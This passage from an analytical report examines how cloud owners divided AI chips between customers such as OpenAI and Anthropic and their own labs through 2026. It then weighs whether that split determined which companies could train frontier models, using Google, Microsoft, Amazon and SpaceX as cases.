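| Google Cloud's share of Google's computing | not published | not published | around half | Google's forecast |

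The combined total for 2024 needs some explanation. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so it was about 6.7 million a year earlier. If the five largest hyperscalers' share of the stock rose steadily between Epoch AI's figures of 63% for early 2024 and 71% for the end of 2025, it was about 66% at the end of 2024:

6.7 million × 0.66 − 0.83 million (Meta) = 3.6 million H100e

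Estimating each company's purchases separately gives nearly the same answer: 1.36 million for Google, about 1.2 million for Microsoft, 0.9 million for Amazon and 0.25 million for Oracle. Amazon's figure is the weakest because Epoch AI's sales data spread Trainium2 shipments evenly over 2024, although Amazon didn't make the chip generally available until December. Without Trainium2 chips, the four fleets would total about 3.4 million, and the labs' share at the end of 2024 would be almost 18%.

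The labs' shares are upper bounds because they assume that one of the four companies owned every chip the labs used. Some belonged to CoreWeave, which had about 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, nearly all H100s or H200s, and about 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic had used all of CoreWeave's chips, they would have used 9% of the four companies' fleets at the end of 2024 and 18% at the end of 2025. These shares are surely too low, since CoreWeave had other customers, but the share still rises.

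Measured against running chips, the upper bound rises from about 23% to 33%. This assumes that 71% of the four companies' chips were running at the end of 2024, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Google, and that about 9 million H100e were running a year later.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Using Epoch AI's spending-based estimates of OpenAI's computing, the two labs' share rises from 19% to 24%, about half the increase that the power-based estimates give. Anthropic's total for 2024 could be anywhere from 145,000 to 298,000 H100e.

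OpenAI and Anthropic contributed about equally to the increase. OpenAI's share of the four fleets rose from 10% to about 15%, and Anthropic's from just under 6% to 10%. Anthropic's allocation grew almost sixfold in the year, while the four fleets grew a little more than threefold.

The larger share for these two labs may have come from other cloud customers rather than from the owners' own teams. At Google, Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 44% of the chips Google had running, compared with 46% in 2025. But Epoch AI got the 2024 percentage by projecting its 2025 estimate backward and widening the range, and calls it "a fairly unprincipled guess", so the two percentages can't show whether DeepMind's share changed.

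### From exclusive supply to several suppliers

Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI are the best record of how a chip owner and its largest customer changed their arrangement. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it first invested in the lab in 2019, and it kept that role when it invested again in January 2023. OpenAI therefore had to get any additional computing through Azure.

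Microsoft bought an estimated 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024, compared with 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google, according to Omdia figures reported by Fortune (2024). OpenAI's computing capacity grew by about 281,000 H100 equivalents that year, equal to 58% of Microsoft's purchases. Without those chips, Microsoft would have bought about 204,000, roughly as many as Amazon. Supplying OpenAI may therefore account for nearly all of Microsoft's lead over the other cloud companies in 2024.

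The 58% is again an upper limit, because Microsoft was also renting chips, including some from Oracle, according to Epoch AI. In June 2024, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI announced that Azure would use Oracle's data centers to provide more capacity for OpenAI.

In January 2025, on the day OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data center project, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to supply it before buying elsewhere. Microsoft could now turn down some of OpenAI's requests without limiting the lab's growth, and keep the chips for Copilot or other customers.

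OpenAI's suppliers changed quickly after that. It signed contracts worth $22 billion with CoreWeave during 2025, according to Epoch AI, and made an agreement with Google. By December, Oracle's Abilene campus had received chips for OpenAI equivalent to about 243,000 H100s. That equals 18% of the 1.36 million H100 equivalents OpenAI added during the year.

In October 2025, Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal as well, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. These terms have opposite effects on the split of Microsoft's chips, because OpenAI could take all its further growth to other suppliers, but Microsoft had also promised it a great deal of future capacity. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, $250 billion would rent an average of 2.8 million H100e for six years, more than OpenAI was using from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. This figure gives only a sense of scale,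 because the companies haven't said how they will spread the spending, some of it will go to ordinary computing, and chips are likely to get cheaper for their speed.

Under the October agreement, Azure remained the only cloud through which developers could buy direct access to OpenAI's models. By May 2026, Amazon's Bedrock also hosted them, according to Epoch AI, so some of the chips that serve OpenAI's models to businesses are now Amazon's.

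In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement and ended OpenAI's 20% share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. This weakened the case for counting the chips that run those models in OpenAI's total. Using Epoch AI's high estimate for hosting, the total at the end of 2025 would be about 2.2 million H100e with those chips and 1.74 million without them. Including them before April and excluding them afterward would therefore show a 20% drop in OpenAI's computing, even though the renegotiation itself moved no chips.

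OpenAI's share of Microsoft's fleet has not clearly risen or fallen over the whole period. OpenAI used about 40% of the chips Microsoft owned at the end of 2023 and 32% at the end of 2024, if all of its computing ran on Microsoft's hardware. At the end of 2025 it used about 35%, if 70% of its computing was still on Microsoft's chips. All three figures could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. OpenAI's total computing grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, and Microsoft's fleet seems to have grown nearly as much.

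### What cloud growth shows in 2026

Google Cloud's revenue grew 48% year over year in the last quarter of 2025, then 63%, 82% and 103% in the next three quarters. Azure's growth rose from 39% at the end of 2025 to 48% in the September 2026 quarter. Faster revenue growth doesn't necessarily mean that cloud customers were getting a larger share of the chips.

Cloud revenue can grow quickly without much change in the split. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue grew 121% in the year to August 2026 because the company had more chips to rent. Customers were already using nearly all its AI chips, so the split can hardly have changed. At Google, forecasts put Cloud's share of computing at around half in 2025 and just over half in 2026, while Cloud's revenue growth rate more than doubled.

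For the part of cloud revenue that comes from AI chips, the relationship is:

growth in AI revenue = growth of the fleet × change in Cloud's share × change in revenue per H100e

Each term is a multiple of the previous year's value, so an unchanged share is 1. An outsider knows none of the terms exactly. Suppose that a year ago Google Cloud had revenue of 100, with 30 from AI chips and 70 from storage, office software and other services (these numbers are invented). The other services grow 20%, to 84. If total revenue rises 103%, to 203, AI revenue must be 119, about four times the previous year's. If each H100e also brings in 20% more revenue, Google Cloud is using about 3.3 times as many.

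Whether that is a larger share depends on how much Google's whole fleet grew. If the fleet tripled, Cloud's share rose from 50% to 55%. If it quadrupled, Cloud's share fell to 41%, even though Cloud's revenue doubled that year. Both are plausible, since Google's running fleet grew about 3.6-fold in 2025.

Revenue per H100e has changed. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. As contracts come up for renewal, this raises revenue without any change in who uses the chips. A shift from renting out chips to selling models' answers can have the same effect. Google's cloud revenue can also include sales of TPU systems, which then leave its fleet.

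A company's own account of where it put its chips is better evidence. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft mentioned additional capacity for Foundry's customers, but it did not say how many chips.

### The labs' growing share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the AI computing running worldwide at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that this share would keep growing, because the two labs were adding computing faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI had been roughly quadrupling its computing each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

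Several plans for 2026 support the argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI points out that newer chips do more work per dollar, so OpenAI's capacity could more than triple. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, close to its total for 2025. Some outside forecasts put each lab at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the hyperscalers' capital spending was growing about 70% a year, which Epoch AI thinks implies that the world's computing capacity will double or triple. Li later estimated 2.6-fold growth for the year to mid-2026, which is within that range.

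To show where this could lead, Epoch AI supposes that the two labs start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing every year while the world's triples. Their share after *t* years is then:

20% × (4/3)^*t*

If the trend continued, the labs' share of the world's AI chips would double to 40% in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a "naïve illustration", and the trend would be hard to sustain. In the first year, everyone else's computing could still grow 2.75-fold. The labs would start the fifth year with 63% of the world's chips, and everyone else's total could grow by only 28% that year. "Everyone else" includes DeepMind, Meta, Google's and Microsoft's products, and every other cloud customer. The hyperscalers could add few chips for their own teams, just when the labs were showing how much those chips could earn.

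There are other reasons for doubt. The evidence that the labs are outpacing the industry comes mainly from 2025. OpenAI's share of all the chips sold so far seems to have been about 6% at the end of both 2023 and 2024, then rose to almost 9% in 2025. The 2023 figure is probably a little high, because Epoch AI's sales data for that year cover only Nvidia's and Google's chips. Even so, one year of faster growth is weak evidence of a trend. Much of the world's capacity is also already under long contracts, and demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be growing quickly.

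The total supply of AI chips could also limit the labs' growth. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Epoch AI estimates that, even with better chips, quadrupling their computing every year after that would require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

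If the two labs do take a larger share of the world's computing, the four cloud companies won't necessarily supply it. To grow from 1.4 gigawatts to 5 or 6, Anthropic would have to add about 4 gigawatts in 2026. The TPUs it has ordered from Broadcom account for one gigawatt of that, and the chips it rents from SpaceX probably draw about half a gigawatt, so more than a third of its growth would come from outside the four fleets. Anthropic's share of the world's chips could rise a good deal in 2026 even if Amazon and Google kept the same fraction of their fleets for their own work.

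## Whether the split decides which firms can train frontier models

In August 2026, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. They blamed this partly on Google Cloud (GCP), which had sold huge amounts of computing to Gemini's competitors. Their complaint relies on a more general argument, which would apply to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as well:

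1. To train a frontier model, one developer has to control a very large block of chips for months, and it needs more chips for research.
2. Chips that an owner has promised to customers can't supply that block.
3. So what a lab can train depends on the capacity it controls, not on how many chips its parent company owns.

The argument is only about a limit. A lab with plenty of chips can still train a poor model.

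### How many chips a frontier model takes

Google trained PaLM in 2022 on the equivalent of about 850 H100s. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s in 2024 and used 32,000 in 2025 for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. The sites available to the largest labs have grown even faster.

| Site | H100e (estimates) | Date | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's cluster for frontier models | 100,000 | end of 2024 | Meta |
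| Colossus 1, Memphis | 276,000 | end of 2025 | xAI |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | 470,000 | end of 2025 | Anthropic |
| Stargate, Abilene | about 750,000 | September 2026 | OpenAI |

The number of chips at a site limits how large a training run can be there, but a run may use far fewer. Meta's Behemoth needed less than a third as many H100s as the company's cluster had. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene but may not have used every chip there.

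A lab with fewer chips can also run them for longer, because:

computing in a run = number of chips × time × share of peak speed achieved

A lab could use 25,000 H100e for 360 days instead of 100,000 for 90 days. But it would finish nine months later, and the computing used in frontier training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, a frontier run would be about three times as large by then.

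Final training runs also account for less than half of what labs spend on R&D compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers OpenAI and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training in 2025, or around 870,000 H100e at the end of the year. A lab whose only chips were 100,000 borrowed for three months couldn't do the experiments that make a large run worth starting.

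A better model doesn't always need a larger training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, an earlier model, according to Epoch AI, which thinks OpenAI was under pressure to release GPT-5 quickly. But GPT-5 probably took more computing in total once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The example weakens the case that developers need an ever larger block of chips, but they may still need a large research fleet.

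Some labs also do well with far fewer chips. Epoch AI (2026) describes the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive despite having less computing power. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Google's best model on a test of office work in late October. It does much worse on very long tasks, scoring 13 out of 100 on one such test, compared with 45 to 73 for current models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Amazon, 2026). Fewer chips may explain part of that gap, but so could differences in training methods.

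### Chips that customers have rented

A typical contract gives a customer its chips for five years, which is longer than a lab takes to develop several generations of models. Kan and colleagues write that Google sold computing to its rivals on long contracts, with no prospect of returning it to DeepMind. They also estimate that more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027 will be sold directly to Anthropic, so Google will never be able to use them.

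So the second premise is true of particular chips, but the owner may still be able to find a block of the same size in at least four other places.

Some of the chips that serve customers aren't promised to any particular customer. Google was using about 0.60 million H100e to serve Gemini to businesses at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Google counts these chips as Cloud's, but it can reassign them if it is willing to disappoint customers, as it seems to have done with Meta.

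A lab can also free chips by serving its models more efficiently. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100e for inference at the end of 2025. If it halved the computing needed for each answer and demand stayed the same, it would free about 435,000 H100e, more than Colossus 1 has. But demand rarely stays the same, and Google was short of chips in 2026 even after large cuts in its serving costs.

New deliveries are probably the largest source of chips for a training site. Google's running fleet grew by almost 2.5 million H100e during 2025, and a tenth of that growth would nearly equal Colossus 1. An owner could rent out all its old chips and still build a training site from the next deliveries, unless it had promised those to customers too. Oracle has promised much of its future capacity, and by October 2026 AWS had sold most of its capacity for 2027.

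Finally, an owner can lease more chips from another company. Microsoft's contract with Nebius should give its researchers about 270,000 H100e, mostly at one site. The owners can't all do this at once, because somebody else has to give up the chips. Leasing also costs much more than owning, as Google found with SpaceX.

Rented-out chips mostly make it slower and more expensive for a rich company to assemble a block of chips for training, but they may well make it impossible for a company without spare cash.

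### The five labs at the end of 2025

By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's lab wasn't clearly ahead of the others. It should have been far ahead if chip ownership decided who could train frontier models.

| Lab | H100e used (90% range) | Parent's owned fleet | Lab's part of that fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | none; rents nearly everything | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 4.98 million | 32% |
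| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | none; rents nearly everything | – |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 2.3 million | 39% |
| xAI | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | about 0.55 million at Colossus | all of it |

Meta's lab and xAI also used some rented chips, which the last column leaves out.

DeepMind could still have been the largest user. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is roughly a 40% chance that it had more computing power than OpenAI. But although Google owned nearly three times as many chips as OpenAI was using, that advantage almost disappears after subtracting the chips used by customers and Google's other products.

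These totals include inference, so they overstate what each lab could use to develop models:

research capacity = chips the lab controls × (1 − share used for inference)

Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. If its chips were divided the same way, about 60% of them, or 0.72 million H100e, were for research and training. DeepMind may have had about as many, if Google's consumer products were using 0.25 million of its chips. On these estimates, OpenAI's 0.87 million was only about a fifth more than either rival had, although it had 46% more total computing than Anthropic.

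How a lab divides its computing power between research and inference can matter as much as how its cloud provider divides chips between customers and internal use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic put about 80% of its computing spending into research and development. At that rate, its December 2025 fleet would have provided 0.95 million H100e for research, more than OpenAI had.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest evidence for the conclusion. Both reached the frontier while owning almost no chips. Microsoft did not reach it, although it owned twice as much computing power as OpenAI was using. For training, a long rental contract gives a lab nearly everything that owning the chips would.

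Ownership still affects how much capacity a lab can afford. OpenAI's research fleet would cost about $13 billion a year at $1.70 per H100e-hour. The same fleet would cost Google under $7.6 billion a year at less than $1 per H100e-hour.

A lab's computing capacity is partly a result of its success as well as a cause. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which helps it pay for chips and raise money for more. A lab that falls behind finds it harder to outbid others, even if its parent company owns a large fleet of chips. So a list of labs with many chips and good models doesn't show how much the chips contributed.

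### SpaceX after leasing out Colossus 1

In May 2026, SpaceX took the risk described in this argument when it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, until then one of the two main sites for SpaceX's own lab, and part of Colossus 2. It later signed leases with Google and with Reflection AI, a model startup that pays $150 million a month.

| | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2, mid-2026 | 1.4 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
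| Anthropic, Colossus 1 | −0.28 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Anthropic, part of Colossus 2 | −0.27 million | inferred, if these are 105,000 Blackwells |
| Google, from October | −0.28 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Reflection AI | −0.05 million | inferred, at the price Google pays |
| **Left for SpaceX's own lab** | **0.52 million** | subtraction |

Epoch AI estimates the lab's capacity in mid-2026 at around 1.1 million H100e, but that figure subtracts only Colossus 1 and predates the Google lease. Counting the Google lease as well, SpaceX has leased out more than 60% of its computing and kept about four fifths as much as its lab had in December 2025. The computing it kept is still 16 times what Meta used for Behemoth.

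The low figure also depends on SpaceX adding no chips after the middle of the year. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 alone will have about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. SpaceX's researchers would then have roughly 1.2 million after the leases, nearly twice what they had in December 2025.

SpaceX's lab has kept releasing models. Grok 4.7 scored 1,638 on the office-work test in October, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,609. This fits the third step of the argument quite well, because the lab still controlled a large block of modern chips. It counts against the simpler rule that a company renting out most of its chips must have given up on training frontier models.

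Kan and colleagues contrast Google with SpaceX and Meta, which they say earn money from spare capacity and can take it back for research. The ability to take it back is less valuable if doing so means giving up more than a billion dollars a month.

### Microsoft's and Amazon's models in late 2026

At the end of 2025, Microsoft and Amazon together owned AI chips equivalent to about 6 million Nvidia H100s, but neither had a model among the leaders. By December 2026, both were closer to having one.

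On October 15, Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), 80 billion of which it uses at a time. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff that it was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took a quarter as much computing to train. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, adds that Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it has about OpenAI's models.

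A base model has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, so Microsoft still had to do the later stages. GPT-5.6 was also no longer OpenAI's best model. Part of the saving may come from training later, since methods improve every year.

Still, the comparison suggests that the split didn't hold Microsoft back. If OpenAI's base model took 100,000 H100e for 90 days (an invented figure), a quarter of that would be 25,000 H100e, or less than 1% of the chips Microsoft had running at the end of 2025. Even the full 100,000 would be under 4%. Microsoft could have supplied that many chips under any split consistent with the evidence.

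In November, Microsoft released seven smaller or more specialized models and promoted them on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) says that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they cover only coding. They fit its stated aim of nearly matching each leading model a few months later for much less money.

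Amazon's position is easier to judge because it published a long table of results with its new model, Ergo, on December 1. Anyone can download and run Ergo. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, both from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra are closed models, which customers can use only through the models' developers or a cloud company.

| Test (higher is better) | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
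|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (programming, Amazon's own) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (harder programming) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 67.9 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 44.9 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Ergo matches the closed models on the easiest of these tests and gets about half their scores or less on the last three. It beats the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on all five. So Amazon had one of the best downloadable models in December, but was behind the frontier.

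Amazon's late start is a simpler explanation for the gap than Anthropic's hold on Amazon's chips. The team behind Ergo was only 11 months old, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). Amazon also designed Ergo to be fast and cheap, and would probably have trained a larger model if it had wanted the highest possible scores.

Neither company is a good test of the argument, because nobody outside them knows how many chips their model developers control. Amazon's results would support the third step if its team had 50,000 H100e, but would show that a large block of chips isn't enough if it had 500,000.

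### Gemini 4

Google is a better test, since there are estimates of its lab's capacity and its critics made predictions in advance.

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive and become its chairman (Nolan 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start a company. Google had also quietly canceled Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Kan and colleagues. They ranked Gemini eighth or ninth among model families and put its chances of leading again at almost zero. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, expected the departures to do less damage than the headlines suggested, but thought Google was further behind than most people believed.

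If the median estimates for the end of 2025 are right, DeepMind reached this low point with more computing power than Anthropic had, so a shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation.

Google was already training Gemini 4. According to 9to5Google (2026), Pichai had told investors in July that the next generation would need much larger base models and that frontier development came first when Google allocated TPUs. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October and announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks later.

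Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests and is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That was nine points more than Argon and put Carbon ahead of the previous leader, Opus 5.5, with 58, and GPT-6 Astra, with 57, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). On a separate index of coding agents, Carbon came second to Opus 5.5, with 59 points to 62, although Google has usually been weak at coding.

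A one-point lead is small, and Google at first gave Carbon only to selected users, starting with people who defend computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two weeks later. Kan and colleagues had also expected Meta and SpaceX to overtake Google by the end of the year, and both were ahead of Carbon on the office-work test. But Kan and colleagues had given Google no chance of returning to the frontier, and it did so within three months.

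Google did this while its cloud business was growing faster than ever. *‘Pulling Out All the Stops’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) points out that Google announced Carbon alongside results showing that Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year. Google gave Cloud around half of its computing and evidently still had enough to train a leading model.

The critics could still be right about later models. Google trained Carbon on chips it had by the middle of 2026, and most of the TPU sales the critics object to come later. Those sales could leave DeepMind short of chips in 2027 or 2028, even though it had enough for Gemini 4.

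The three labs with the most computing capacity at the end of 2025 were also the top three in the index in October 2026, though in a different order. The capacity estimates separate the leading group from the rest fairly well, but they don't predict which lab will be first within it.

### How much of a fleet a frontier lab needs

The split matters more at some companies than at others, because the share of a fleet that a research program needs depends on the size of the fleet:

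share needed = chips for research and training ÷ chips running

Using OpenAI's 0.87 million H100e as the size of a frontier research program at the end of 2025 gives the following shares.

| Owner | Chips running, H100e | Share needed | Internal share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.42 million | 25% | around 50% (company forecast) |
| Microsoft | 2.8 million | 31% | 39%, perhaps 15–60% (inferred) |
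| Amazon | 2.0 million | 44% | 30%, perhaps 5–55% (inferred) |
| Oracle | 0.8 million | 109% | a few percent (inferred) |

Google could have supplied a research program of OpenAI's size from half of its internal chips. After doing the same, Microsoft would have had about 0.2 million H100e left for Copilot, Bing and everything else, which is probably too few. Amazon would have had to take chips back from customers or lease more, unless it was keeping a larger share of its chips than the best guess suggests. Oracle's entire fleet would have been too small to supply such a program.

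At the end of 2025, the split could have decided whether Amazon, and perhaps Microsoft, was able to run a research program as large as OpenAI's. At Google and Oracle, the size of the fleet determined the answer regardless of the split. A smaller program would require a smaller share of each company's chips. Amazon, for example, would have needed 36% of its running chips to match Anthropic's program, which had 0.72 million H100e.

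The thresholds will rise if leading labs keep growing faster than the owners' fleets. If research programs quadruple each year while Google's fleet triples, the share Google needs would rise from 25% to 34% after one year, 45% after two and 60% after three. An even split with Cloud would stop being enough during the third year.

For a lab above the threshold, the split affects how much it can try at once. If Cloud's share of Google's fleet had been 60% instead of 50%, and DeepMind's share of the remainder had stayed the same, DeepMind would have had 0.78 million H100e for research and consumer products instead of 0.97 million. The difference is nearly enough for two simultaneous training runs of 100,000 H100e each, or for many more small experiments. DeepMind could still have trained Gemini 4, but it could have tested fewer ideas before building them into a large run.

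### What chips don't provide

Better methods can replace a lot of computing. If Suleyman's comparison is right, Microsoft got as much from one chip as OpenAI had got from four, a bigger gain than Microsoft could plausibly get by dividing its fleet differently. Data can also matter. SpaceX bought Cursor, and their teams now develop models together. Cursor's customers presumably provide useful data on how programmers work with AI, which SpaceX couldn't get by keeping more GPUs for itself.

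A company also has to want a frontier model enough to pay for it. Kan and colleagues think Google's main problem was a lack of conviction, which led it to sell so many chips. If so, the split partly reflects how much a company expects from its own lab. A company that doesn't expect much will rent out more chips, and an outsider may then blame the rentals when the lab does badly. Pichai's account of forgone revenue suggests that Google's conviction was stronger than Kan and colleagues thought, at least by October.

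Skilled researchers are scarce as well. DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). How a firm divides its chips can affect whether it attracts and keeps researchers, because they want to work where they can run experiments. When Meta was recruiting for its new lab in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised more computing power per researcher than any other company offered.

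Researchers who leave a chip owner's lab can also become customers of its cloud. Google has invested in Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, and Google Cloud supplies its computing, according to FutureSearch. Some people who used DeepMind's half of Google's chips will now use the cloud division's share.
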